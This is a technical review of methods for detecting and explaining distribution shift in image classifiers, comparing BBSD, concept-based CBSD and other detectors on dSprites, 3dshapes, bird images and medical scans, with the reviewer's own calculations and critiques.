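On dSprites, the results depended on whether the shift affected the task label. When Wijaya and colleagues removed images of one shape, BBSD and CBSD detected the shift, but principal components and random projection did not. When they shifted scale or position, CBSD detected the change, but BBSDh missed it at every batch size. BBSDs detected it only in some cases with large batches.

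The BBSDh result was certain in advance because the factors are independent. It is a useful check that the experiment worked, but it is weak evidence of how often BBSDh would fail on data with correlated factors. The BBSDs result is more informative because theory does not determine how much a classifier's confidence depends on scale.

Principal components and random projection detected position shifts better than BBSD did. This fits the pixel measurements for dSprites, where changing a position alters more than twice as many pixels as changing the shape. Movement therefore affects both methods strongly and can mask a change in shape. The shape knockout result contradicts Wijaya and colleagues' suggestion that these methods can detect any type of shift because they aren't trained for a particular task.

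Across the nine shifts plotted for dSprites at medium intensity, BBSD performed about as well as CBSD on four and worse on five. On 3dshapes, it did about as well on six and worse on three. Part of this difference arises because the 3dshapes label includes scale as well as shape, so more of the possible shifts affect it. With small shifts, CBSD was only slightly better than the other methods on both datasets.

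CBSD therefore had an advantage only for shifts in factors unrelated to the task. Wijaya and colleagues describe BBSD's performance as similar to CBSD's for noise, edited images and knockouts.

They also report that CBSD produced lower p-values than BBSD, and interpret this as more confident detection. This comparison is weak because CBSDh runs a separate test for each factor, and the smallest of several p-values tends to be low even without a shift. For five independent tests, the median of the smallest p-value is about 0.13, compared with 0.5 for a single test. They don't explain how they combined the p-values, so some of the difference may come from the number of tests.

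The size of CBSD's advantage is also hard to state because the short workshop paper shows its detection rates almost entirely in plots. It gives no figure comparable to the 47 percent that BBSDs reached with 100 images in the earlier study.

### Why hard outputs won on 3dshapes

Soft outputs had clearly outperformed hard ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On 3dshapes, however, Wijaya and colleagues found that the hard-output detectors, BBSDh and CBSDh, performed significantly better than the soft-output ones, BBSDs and CBSDs, on three of the nine shifts. All three shifts affected the task label.

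They attribute this to the subtle differences between classes. The 3dshapes task has eight scales for each shape, and objects of neighbouring sizes look similar. The network may divide its probability between neighbouring classes, which blurs the differences that a test is meant to detect. Hard outputs avoid the problem because they keep only the most probable class. This explanation is plausible, and the classifier's perfect accuracy does not rule it out, since the correct class could be only slightly more probable than the others every time.

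But hard outputs could also work better if the network were always right and almost certain. If one of the 32 classes were removed, its share would fall from 3.1 percent to zero. The chi-squared test measures this drop relative to the small number of images expected in the class, so the absence stands out. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the absolute gap of 3.1 percentage points, and the Bonferroni correction for 32 outputs makes its threshold stricter.

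The next table shows roughly how many images each test needs in both samples to detect a knockout in 80 percent of runs. The figures assume a classifier that is always right and almost fully confident, and they are not from the paper.

| Knockout | Chi-squared on predicted classes | Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, half of one class in 3 | 200 | 400 |
| 3dshapes, half of one class in 32 | 5,000 | 34,000 |
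| 3dshapes, all of one class in 32 | 800 | 8,000 |

The chi-squared test needs about half as many images on dSprites, but only a seventh to a tenth as many on 3dshapes. The number of classes alone could therefore explain why hard outputs did better on one dataset and not on the other. This is uncertain because Wijaya and colleagues also tested soft outputs with MMD and do not specify which test produced the plotted curves. One could check it by rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 and rerunning the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If blurred probabilities were the problem, rounding should help a lot.

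By the same calculation, CBSDh should do worse than BBSDh at detecting the removal of a whole class. BBSDh has a separate category for each combination of scale and shape, so it needs about 800 images. CBSDh tests scale and shape separately. The removed class is only one of four with the same scale, so that scale's share falls from 12.5 to 9.7 percent. Detecting this takes about 3,500 images even without a correction for multiple tests. Wijaya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CBSD did as well as or better than the other methods in all cases. Both CBSDh and BBSDh would detect this shift in the largest batches, so the difference should appear mainly in batches of around 1,000.

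### The objection about unequal supervision

CBSD was the only method trained on labels for every factor, and Wijaya and colleagues then shifted those same factors. BBSD used only the task labels, and principal components and random projection used no labels. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the additional labels.

A fairer test would withhold the labels for one factor and then shift that factor. For example, one could train the CBSD network on shape, rotation and position, and then remove large objects. If the network predicted those three factors perfectly, CBSDh would miss the shift for the same reason as BBSDh. In practice it might detect the shift, because the network makes errors on position and rotation, and these errors may depend on an object's size. The paper has no such experiment, so its results do not show how CBSD handles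 an unlabelled factor.

The choice of baselines also favours CBSD. Wijaya and colleagues did not include a source-versus-target classifier or an untrained autoencoder. Both work without factor labels, and either might have detected the shifts in scale and position. Including them would make it clearer whether detecting these shifts requires factor labels or whether a shape classifier is just poorly suited to the task.

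Wijaya and colleagues do not treat the labels as an unfair advantage. In their view, an ordinary classifier is likely to keep only the minimum information needed for its task, so a detector that must respond to other changes needs a representation that preserves information about them. CBSD obtains one by training on named factors. The labels also let it report which factor changed instead of only raising an alarm. This could help the operator work out whether a shift is malicious or what new data to collect.

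This is a good argument for using CBSD when the relevant factors are known and labels are affordable. A hospital that worries about changes in patients' ages or the angle of an X-ray could reasonably label those properties and monitor them. It is a weaker argument that CBSD detects shifts better than BBSD in general. A hospital's list of factors would be incomplete, unlike the list in dSprites, and CBSD could miss a shift in a factor that isn't listed.

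Kazhdan and colleagues, a group that includes three of the four people behind CBSD, were already concerned about the effort of labelling data. They compared concept-based methods with methods that learn factors from few or no labels, and presented the choice as a trade-off that nobody had yet studied systematically. A detector built on one of the less supervised methods would be a natural middle ground between BBSD and CBSD, but the CBSD experiments did not include one.

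### Later work on the two datasets

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published replication of the CBSD experiment and no later study comparing detection rates on dSprites or 3dshapes, so the central results rest on one paper. A replication would be most useful for BBSDs, principal components and random projection, because their performance could depend on details of the networks and the shifts.

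The closest later experiment uses a two-sample test on dSprites without factor labels. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) trained a variational autoencoder on hearts only and used it to reduce each image to a 10-number representation. It compared 200 squares with a second group of 40 squares and 160 ellipses, and computed the p-value with a permutation test on the distance between the two groups' average representations.

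To find out which images cause an alarm, they gave each image an influence score, the amount by which the test statistic falls when that image is left out. Ellipses mostly had positive scores, and the squares in the mixed group mostly had negative ones. The p-value rose as they removed the images with the highest scores, which is expected if those images caused the difference.

This suggests that a representation can preserve a difference in shape even if its network was not trained on either shape and has no labels for them. But the shift was large. The total variation distance between the two groups is 80 percent, about ten times the distance produced by removing half of the largest dSprites objects. Javanbakhat and colleagues also report no detection rates, so their experiment does not show whether such a detector could compete with CBSD on smaller shifts.

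Other recent work uses natural images. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues (2025) automatically extract visual concepts from photographs of food, wolves and foxes, so they don't need factor labels. They do not compare their method with CBSD. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares four standard tests, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD, on aerial and satellite images. Its shifted images come from separate data sources, which may differ in many ways at once, so the study cannot isolate a single factor as the dSprites experiments did.

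## Naming the factor that shifted

An operator who sees only an alarm knows that the images have changed, but not how. If large objects have become rare, the operator may need to collect more pictures of them. If the camera has started to produce noise, it needs repair. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, point out that most research stops at detection and leaves a person to work out what changed and how to respond. In one of their examples, a fall in monthly sales could come from a temporary supply problem or a lasting change in what customers want, and the right response depends on the cause.

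Showing typical examples can help the operator. Rabanser and colleagues listed this as a goal alongside detection, and it worked for the slanted sixes in MNIST. It works less well for a knockout, because the images left in the target all look ordinary.

Another way to explain a shift is to name the factor that shifted. On dSprites and 3dshapes, the tester chooses which factor to shift, so an explanation that names a different one is wrong.

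### The concept shift score

CBSD tests each factor separately, which gives a test statistic t_i for each factor i. Wijaya and colleagues use the p-values to decide which factors have shifted. To rank how strongly each one shifted, they introduce the concept shift score:

score_i = t_i / Σ_l t_l

For example, suppose the statistics for shape, scale, rotation and the two positions are 2, 60, 38, 30 and 30. They add up to 160, so scale has a score of 37.5 percent and rotation about 24 percent.

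The table shows which factors had the highest scores after each injected shift:

| Dataset | Injected shift | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Class knockout (one shape) | Shape |
| dSprites | Scale | Scale |
| dSprites | Shape and scale | Shape and scale |
| dSprites | Horizontal position | Horizontal position |
| dSprites | Vertical position | Vertical position |
| dSprites | Translation of the finished image | Both positions |
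| dSprites | Shear | Rotation |
| dSprites | Gaussian noise | Scale and rotation, though all factors were affected |
| 3dshapes | Floor hue | Floor hue |
| 3dshapes | Wall and object hue | Wall and object hue |
| 3dshapes | Floor hue and shape | Floor hue and shape |
| 3dshapes | Rotation of the finished image | Orientation |

When a labelled factor shifted, the score identified it correctly. Shear and noise do not correspond to any factor in dSprites. The network can represent a slanted square only in terms of the factors it was trained on, and rotation is the closest match because the edges are at new angles. An operator who trusted this result would look for rotated objects instead of distorted images.

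The last row is similar. Orientation in 3dshapes is the direction from which the camera views the room, whereas rotating a finished picture tilts the whole room. Orientation did not change, though it is the nearest available name for what did. An operator could take the wide spread of scores after adding noise as a sign that the cause is not a single factor, but a real shift in every factor would look much the same.

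### The score when nothing has shifted

The scores add up to 100 percent even when nothing has shifted, so one factor always comes first. With CBSDh, when there is no shift, this is usually the factor with the most values, because CBSDh uses chi-squared tests. Without a shift, the average of a chi-squared statistic equals its degrees of freedom. When two samples are compared, that is one less than the number of categories that occur, according to CERN's documentation for its version of the test.

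Without a shift, the average statistics for shape, scale, rotation and the two positions in dSprites are therefore 2, 5, 39, 31 and 31. Rotation accounts for 39 of the total of 108, or about 36 percent, even though it has not shifted.

These figures and the ones below are an original calculation, not results from the paper. The calculation assumes that t_i is the raw chi-squared statistic, as the formula suggests, and that the network predicts every factor perfectly. It would not apply if the published code adjusts the statistics first. The network predicts rotation poorly, but this has little effect on the no-shift figures, because rotation still has 39 degrees of freedom as long as the network sometimes predicts each of the 40 values.

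In the earlier example, where a tester removes half of the largest objects, the shift adds 0.0256n to the average statistic for scale, where n is the number of images in each sample. The table shows each factor's average statistic as a share of the total:

| Images in each sample | Shape | Scale | Rotation | Each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2% | 5% | 36% | 29% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% | 35% | 28% |
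| 500 | 2% | 15% | 32% | 26% |
| 1,300 | 1% | 27% | 28% | 22% |
| 2,500 | 1% | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 72% | 11% | 9% |

With 500 images, a single test on scale detects the shift in four out of five runs. But scale's score at that sample size is only about 15 percent, lower than the scores for rotation and both positions. An operator would receive a correct alarm with a chart in which the wrong factor scores highest.

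The average statistic for scale overtakes that for rotation only at about 1,300 images, where 5 + 0.0256n reaches 39. Because the statistics vary by chance, scale would still have the higher statistic in only about half of the runs at that size, and in 95 percent of them at roughly 2,500 images. If the source sample contains all 15,000 validation images, the averages cross at a target batch of about 850. For the weakest knockout, which removes a tenth of the largest objects, they cross at about 46,000 images in each sample, far more than the largest batch in the benchmark.

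Shape and scale start near the bottom, so their first places in the published rankings are good evidence that the score can identify a factor when the shift and the batch are large enough. Rotation and the two positions start near the top, so their high scores are less convincing. Wijaya and colleagues do not state the batch sizes behind the rankings or report scores for runs without a shift. They report that CBSDs gave similar rankings. That method uses different statistics, which may start out more evenly distributed, but its scores also have to add up to 100 percent.

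The same arithmetic explains why scale scored much higher than shape on 3dshapes, presumably after a class knockout, even though the task label combines both factors. With eight scales and four shapes, removing one class takes away a quarter of the objects of one scale but only an eighth of the objects of one shape. Scale also has more degrees of freedom, 7 compared with 3. Together, these differences make the average statistic for scale 2.3 to 2.5 times as large as the one for shape at any batch size.

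Ranking the factors by p-value avoids the problem, because p-values account for the degrees of freedom. With 500 images, typical statistics are 17.8 for scale (p-value about 0.003) and 39 for rotation (about 0.47), so scale ranks first. If nothing has shifted, each factor is about equally likely to have the lowest p-value.

A tester who prefers a score can subtract the degrees of freedom from each statistic and divide by √(2 × degrees of freedom), the statistic's standard deviation without a shift. In this example, that gives about 4 for scale and 0 for the other factors. Just dividing by the degrees of freedom would give every factor the same average, but the score would vary most for shape, so shape would rank first too often.

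Adjusted statistics, like p-values, do not measure how large a shift is. The operator can look at the predicted values to see its size. Knowing that the largest objects have fallen from 17 to 9 percent of the total is more useful than knowing that scale has a score of 40 percent.

### Matching latent variables to factors

CBSD needs a label for every factor of every training image. A β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder, can learn a representation without labels. Its encoder maps each image to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several latent variables. Training rewards accurate copies of the images and penalises latent variables whose distributions differ from a standard normal. β sets the weight of this penalty, and values above 1 can encourage each latent variable to represent a single factor. If one variable represents brightness, for instance, unusual values of it suggest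 unusual brightness.

Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, tried this on nuScenes, a set of street scenes recorded from cars. They trained a separate network for each of three factors. The network for time of day learned from 1,000 daytime images. They then chose the latent variable that differed most between these images and a mixture of day and night images. At run time, they measured how far this variable was from a standard normal distribution,

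½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

and flagged the image if the result exceeded a threshold.

The time-of-day detector flagged 95 percent of 100 night images and 1 percent of 100 new day images. The traffic detector flagged 74 percent of images with heavy traffic and 10 percent of those with light traffic. The pedestrian detector made no errors, but this is poor evidence that it responds to pedestrians. None of the networks could redraw the pedestrians, and Sundar and colleagues trained and tested the traffic and pedestrian detectors on the same images. The normal images showed light traffic and no pedestrians, and the unusual ones showed heavy traffic and pedestrians, so either detector could have responded to the cars, the people or both.

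The low false-alarm rates are also hard to interpret. The threshold for time of day was the 75th percentile of the training images, so about 25 percent of ordinary day images should have exceeded it, but only 1 percent did. The test images may have been unusually alike, since they came from the same scene.

Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues later used one network for all factors and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021). Rain and brightness are settings in the simulator, so the correct explanation for a shift is known. They trained the network on 6,000 images and matched one latent variable to rain and another to brightness. They used five latent variables together as a general detector.

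The explanations were correct in four test scenes with unusual conditions. When only the rain became heavier than in training, only the rain variable raised an alarm, and the same was true of brightness. When both changed, both variables raised an alarm. In the last scene, the car drove on an unfamiliar road in ordinary weather. The general detector raised an alarm and the two matched variables did not, which correctly suggested some other cause. However, the reported precision for this scene was only 46 percent. (The formula in the paper is the one usually called recall.)

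These results are surprising given how poorly the network separated the factors. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured this with the mutual information gap, which for each factor is the difference between the information in the best latent variable and in the second best, divided by the factor's entropy. It is close to 1 if only one variable contains information about the factor, and 0 if the best two are equally informative. The best network reached 0.0018. The variable matched to rain was almost as sensitive to brightness (0.07 on their measure) as to rain (0.09). Much of the separation between the two may have come from the thresholds, which they tuned over several trial runs. With only one scene of each kind, it is unclear whether the explanations would still be correct at other levels of rain and brightness.

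The paper also uses photographs from nuImages, a related driving dataset, with the numbers of cars and pedestrians as factors. In a scene of 70 images, the pedestrian variable flagged all but the first nine, while the traffic variable flagged none. The paper describes the traffic in this scene as mostly within the training range in one place and as mostly zero in another. The traffic variable was correct if the first description is right, but it missed a shift if the second is, because the training images all contained traffic.

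Both studies looked for images outside the range of the training data. A β-VAE detector of this kind should therefore miss a knockout on dSprites, because every remaining image is within that range. Detecting the knockout would require comparing the distribution of each latent variable between source and target batches. Even then, it could be unclear whether shape or scale had shifted, since the two tend to merge into one latent variable on dSprites.

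### Explaining a shift as movement

Kulinski and Inouye describe a shift with a transport map T, which moves each source example so that the moved examples follow the target distribution. Many maps can do this, so they prefer those that move the examples as little as possible. They also restrict T to forms a person can understand. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the examples into k groups and moves every example in a group by the same amount.

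Simple maps may not reproduce the target exactly, so the operator needs to know how much they leave out:

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved source, target) / W²(source, target)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into another. A map that moves nothing explains 0 percent of the shift, and a perfect map explains 100 percent. The operator can increase k until the map explains enough of the shift or becomes too complicated.

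The method is easiest to use on tabular data. In US census data from 1994, Kulinski and Inouye treated men as the source and women as the target. The share of people earning more than $50,000 a year was 20 percentage points lower among women. Using a map with four clusters, they found the largest difference among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from almost 100 percent to 38 percent.

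Explaining a shift in images first requires a representation whose numbers have a meaning, because moving individual pixel values explains little. In one experiment, Kulinski and Inouye coloured handwritten digits so that the target had redder digits, darker backgrounds or both. A map with three clusters in an autoencoder's representation captured the shift. But they suspected that they could interpret the map only because they already knew what had changed, which an operator would not know.

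They also tried showing pairs of images, each made up of an original and a version translated into the other distribution. In one test, each image contained three digits, and the middle digit was even in the source distribution and odd in the target. The translated images changed only the middle digit, so a person could see the correct explanation. On photographs of celebrities, the method could change hair colour but failed to turn people with a fringe into bald people. Such a failure could mislead an operator, because the pairs would omit a real difference.

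A transport map can identify the right factor and still misdescribe how the data changed. When a knockout shift removes half of the largest dSprites objects, no object changes size. But the optimal transport map from the source scales to the target scales would shrink about 23 percent of all objects by one step, and it would explain 100 percent of the shift. Kulinski and Inouye warn that their explanations may show only correlations and that operators should not read them as causes.

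### Finding the cause among correlated factors

Naming every factor whose frequencies changed can also mislead when factors are correlated. In the earlier example where most of the largest objects are hearts, CBSD would report a shift in both scale and shape if it had enough images, although the tester selected images only by scale. An operator would prefer to learn that only scale was tampered with.

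Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, address a version of this problem in which nobody has observed the factors directly. They assume that the data X are a fixed linear mixture of hidden causes Z, so X = GZ. Each cause is a weighted sum of other causes plus its own random noise. A cause has shifted if those weights or the amount of noise have changed. The method should not name a cause that changed only because another one did.

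The method works in three steps:

1. It uses independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into independent sources, to recover the noise terms in each dataset. Their order and signs are still unknown.
2. It sorts the noise terms by the shape of their distributions, so that the same cause has the same position in every dataset.
3. For each cause, it compares the weights that recover its noise from the data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports a shift.

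Chen and colleagues proved that these steps find exactly the shifted causes when the data are unlimited and the assumptions hold. They assume that at most one noise term follows a normal distribution, that no two terms have the same distribution, and that each term's distribution is the same in every dataset apart from scale.

In simulations with known answers and a million samples, the method made no errors in some settings with five or ten causes. With 40 causes, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed shifts and false reports, fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. On almost 20,000 answers to a 50-question personality test, the method reported shifts in neuroticism and extraversion between men and women, but no shifts between the United States and Britain. Both results agree with earlier psychological research, but they provide weaker support than the simulations because nobody knows the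 true causes of the answers.

In its current form, the method is not suitable for dSprites. The pixels are not a linear mixture of the factors, because moving an object turns some pixels on and others off. Removing the largest objects also changes the shape of the scale distribution, not just its spread, which breaks the assumption about the noise. Chen and colleagues leave images to future work.

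*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* also identifies the features behind a shift, but in tabular data. It uses "concept shift" to mean a change in the labels given the features, also known as concept drift, so its method addresses a different problem from CBSD.

### Comparing thousands of visual features

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses neither factor labels nor a fixed list of causes. It takes embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number, or feature, responds to a single visual concept such as "surfboard".

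LatentDiff compares two sets of images one feature at a time. Let π_A and π_B be the distributions of a feature's values in sets A and B, and let η be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ KL(π_A ‖ η) + ½ KL(π_B ‖ η)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. LatentDiff ranks the features by this value and uses their means to determine in which set each concept is more common. It then names each feature with the closest of 20,000 common English words.

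Flora and colleagues built a benchmark of paired image sets with known differences from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. For example, both sets might contain dogs, but only one includes dogs with surfboards and only the other includes dogs with motorcycles. The distinguishing images make up about 5 to 50 percent of a set. This resembles a complete knockout on dSprites, except that removing surfboards also removes most of the beaches and waves.

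Each answer's score was the similarity in meaning between the missing category and the closest of the top five features. Across 90 pairs of sets, LatentDiff averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff, an earlier method that captions random samples of images and has a language model summarise the differences. VisDiff also tended to do worse when the missing category was rarer, whereas LatentDiff did not.

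A similarity of 0.55 is still far from naming the category. In one comparison, the answer "pasture" scored 0.58 when the missing category was "horse". Horses often stand in pastures, so the sets may really differ in pastures too, but that is not the difference the tester introduced. Only 24 percent of the top-five lists contained the exact name of the missing category, and 8 percent had it first.

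The method can only find differences that its features represent, so it cannot detect that motorcycles are missing if no feature represents them. Flora and colleagues therefore added a second branch, which trains a classifier to find the ten most characteristic images of each set. One model captions these images and a language model summarises the differences. Combining three answers from the features with two from this branch raised the average similarity to 0.68.

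LatentDiff has the same weakness as the concept shift score. It always ranks something first, even if the two sets have the same distribution. The published experiments compare sets that differ, so they do not show how an operator could tell when the top result does not reflect a real shift. A permutation test on the highest divergence would be one way to check.

Much of the difficulty comes from choosing among so many words. When Flora and colleagues limited the answers to 66 labels on MetaShift, another collection of labelled photographs, the first answer was correct for 46 of 100 pairs of sets, and one of the first five was correct for 72. A prediction counted as correct if it matched either of the two labels that distinguished the sets. CBSD's task on dSprites was much easier because it had only five factors to choose from and a network trained to recognise each of them.

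## Whether the results carry over to natural images

The results on dSprites and 3dshapes depend on conditions that photographs rarely meet. CBSD had labels for every factor that could change, its training images covered the whole grid of factor values, and the factors were independent. Wijaya and colleagues also knew in advance which factors they would shift. Other studies have relaxed these conditions, though mostly without running CBSD.

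### A factor missing from the list

BBSDh misses a shift in scale because a perfect shape classifier makes the same predictions whichever scales are common. The same argument applies to CBSDh and any factor not on its list. If the network is always right and the listed factors together are independent of the unlisted one, a shift in the unlisted factor doesn't change the frequencies of the predictions. CBSDh then raises an alarm only as often as it would without a shift, whatever the batch size, and so would a joint test on all the predictions.

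There seems to be no published experiment that trains CBSD on some factors and then shifts another. 3dshapes would suit such an experiment best, because the factor network made no errors on it. A tester could train the network on every factor except wall hue, and then remove half of the images that have one particular wall hue. Repeating this with each factor left out in turn would show how much of CBSD's advantage comes from having the right labels. The comparison would need a CBSD network trained on all six factors, the methods that don't use factor labels, and runs without a shift.

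CBSDh should miss the change in wall hue. Principal components should detect it easily with enough images, because wall hue affects the pixels more than any other factor. The published ranking would therefore probably reverse. The result for CBSDs is harder to predict. Its probabilities might depend on wall hue, for example if a red ball is harder to recognise in front of a red wall, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

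On dSprites, the network's errors could reveal a shift in an unlisted factor, but only if the network errs towards some values more than others. Suppose it misplaces small objects more often than large ones, and its errors are equally likely to be one step left or one step right. Removing large objects would then lower its accuracy but hardly change how often it predicts each position. Errors in rotation are more promising, because several rotation labels fit the same picture of a square, and which one the network predicts could depend on the square's size.

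In photographs, listed and unlisted factors are seldom independent, so a detector is less likely to miss a shift entirely, but its explanation is also less reliable. For example, a hospital may monitor patients' ages but not which scanner was used. If it installs a new scanner in a ward for elderly patients and starts sending more of that ward's images to the model, CBSD will report a shift in age. The report is correct, but the operator could easily overlook the change of scanner.

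In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) treat an incomplete list of concepts as one of three ways a concept-based classifier can fail. They call a list complete if some classifier using only those concepts would give the same distribution of predictions before and after the shift. When the list is incomplete, their method learns additional concepts from unlabelled target images. A shift detector could extend its list in the same way, although someone would still have to work out what the new concepts mean.

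Another failure is that a concept predictor's scores change when the only change to an image is noise or blur. This is a fault in a classifier, but CBSD can detect noise only because of it, since noise is not on its list of factors. A more robust factor network would therefore make CBSD worse at detecting a failing camera.

### New combinations of familiar features

CBSD counts predicted values, so its network must still predict correctly after the shift. This was easy on dSprites, where the training images included every shape at every scale. But in bird photographs, each species has a fixed set of features, so a network can learn to recognise a blue jay and then predict a blue crown without using the part of the image that shows the crown.

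Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested this with 38,400 generated images of birds that have one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They produced the images in four steps:

1. They generated 20 images of each species in Caltech-UCSD Birds and kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier recognised every time.
2. They chose 45 features that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, could identify in real photographs with at least 90 percent accuracy.
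3. They generated 500 images for each of 1,485 pairs of a species and a new feature. They kept the 50 images in which InternVL was most confident about the new feature, and dropped the pair if too few images passed.
4. People checked 40 images per feature, and the team removed unreliable features and pairs. This left 768 pairs with 32 different features.

The image generator tends to produce an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator can easily draw with a yellow crown. The method first averages the two images wherever they are similar, then gradually lets them separate and discards the second image.

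The table shows how well concept bottleneck models trained on real bird photographs recognised the changes. The tests used the 17 features that are also in the models' usual list of 112.

| | Reports the new feature | Stops reporting the old feature | Accuracy on these features in real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
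| A separate network for each feature | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The predictor in the first row is the most relevant to CBSD, whose factor network learns in the same way. The predictor was 96 percent accurate on real photographs, but it missed the new feature in most of the altered images and still reported the old one in almost half of them.

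Bader and colleagues note that every model recognised the new feature less often than a coin toss would. This comparison is a little harsh, because most birds lack most features and "absent" is therefore a sensible answer when a network is uncertain. The separate networks gave that answer almost every time and still got about 78 percent of the labels in real photographs right. People scored 94 percent, which is a better standard, and all the models fell far short of it.

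The species-level labels in the training data cannot fully explain the low score for new features, because training on individual labels lowered that score from 40.8 to 32.8 percent. The species-level labels may still contribute, since they give every blue jay the same features. For the 17 features, only 57.5 percent of the labels on individual photographs agreed with the species label. The artificial look of the images probably doesn't fully explain the low score either, because the separate classifier recognised every unaltered generated bird of these species.

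A shift detector can still work with a poor predictor if the batch is large enough. Suppose no source birds have yellow crowns, but a fifth of the target birds do. By a chi-squared calculation done for this report, a detector with a perfect predictor would need about 35 images in each sample to detect this shift in 80 percent of runs. It would need about 200 with a predictor that identifies 40.8 percent of yellow crowns and wrongly reports one on 4 percent of the other birds. This predictor would also put the increase in yellow crowns at 7 percentage points instead of 20, so the operator would underestimate the change.

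Some shifts only change how often existing combinations occur. If blue jays simply become more common, a network that infers the crown from the species will still be right about the crown, and CBSD should detect the change. Wijaya and colleagues tested this kind of shift, so their results are more likely to carry over to changes in how often familiar birds occur than to the introduction of birds with unfamiliar features.

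Larger image models do not necessarily solve the problem. Bader and colleagues also asked CLIP and similar models to choose the right feature from a group, such as all the crown colours. The best model was right 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for guessing and 92.4 percent for people. The models chose the bird's original feature in 18 to 27 percent of images.

InternVL, however, must have identified the new feature in every image of the final set, because Bader and colleagues discarded the images where it failed. That result is not a fair measure of its accuracy, but people also judged 98.9 percent of the labels correct. A version of CBSD that uses such a model to identify each feature might therefore handle new combinations much better than one that uses a specially trained network.

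### Factors that occur together in training

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied why a network might not learn a feature even when it has labels for it, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They used CLEVR, a program that draws simple three-dimensional scenes, to generate images with two to four objects each. These images are not from 3dshapes. A network had to report which of six shapes were present, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles).

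When the torus and icosphere were strongly correlated in training, the network still recognised the torus but got worse at recognising the icosphere. Its accuracy on uncorrelated test images began to fall at a training correlation of about 0.9, or lower when there was less training data. When cubes and tori always appeared together, the network recognised tori perfectly but was right about cubes only 44 percent of the time. Its accuracy on cylinders also fell, to 77 percent, although cylinders were not part of the correlation. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network normally uses the same visual features to recognise cubes and cylinders.

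An ordinary test set does not reveal this failure, because it has the same correlations as the training data. A CBSD network could therefore have excellent accuracy on held-out images and still be unable to monitor one of its factors. If it reports an icosphere whenever a torus is present, it will miss a shift in which only icospheres become rare, and it will report a shift in both shapes when only tori become rare. The balanced grids of dSprites and 3dshapes avoid this problem.

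Similar errors occurred in photographs. When Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a picture of a bird, their network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. In German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. Removing the 2 from a sign changed the predictions for both digits, but removing the 1 hardly changed either.

In the bird dataset, the network was less accurate on photographs that had only one of two strongly correlated features. But only 119 of the 5,095 pairs that Heidemann and colleagues compared had a correlation above 0.6. The problem may therefore be serious for a minority of features, such as the colours of neighbouring body parts, and mild for most others.

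Training a separate network for each shape limited the side effects. When cubes and tori always occurred together, it raised accuracy on cylinders from 77 to 98 percent. Giving more weight to images with only one of the two correlated shapes also helped, raising accuracy on icospheres from 72 to 81 percent at a correlation of 0.94. However, this weighting requires some images in which the shapes occur separately, which a collection of photographs may not contain. On the altered birds, the separate networks recognised almost none of the new features.

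### Outputs and features in medical images

The clearest support for the dSprites results comes from medicine. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared detectors on four collections of real images:

| Dataset | Images | Task of the classifier | Shifts besides prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Patients' gender |
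| PadChest | Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Patients' gender, two scanners |
| EMBED | Mammograms | Breast density, four classes | Six scanners |
| RETINA | Photographs of the retina | Diabetic eye disease | Three original datasets |

Like a class knockout on dSprites, a prevalence shift changes how common each class is, in this case each diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by choosing which images to include rather than editing them. They repeated each test 200 times.

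One detector, BBSDs, used the classifier's output probabilities, while the others applied MMD to features from an encoder. The most successful encoders were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on unlabeled images.

The output test was the best at detecting changes in prevalence. With 1,000 images, the feature tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. But the output test detected less than 5 percent of the gender shifts in chest X-rays, which is no better than its expected false-alarm rate. A test using self-supervised features detected 85 percent of them with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output test detected 25 percent of the shifts with 250 examinations. The feature tests detected at least 80 percent, except when the encoder was untrained.

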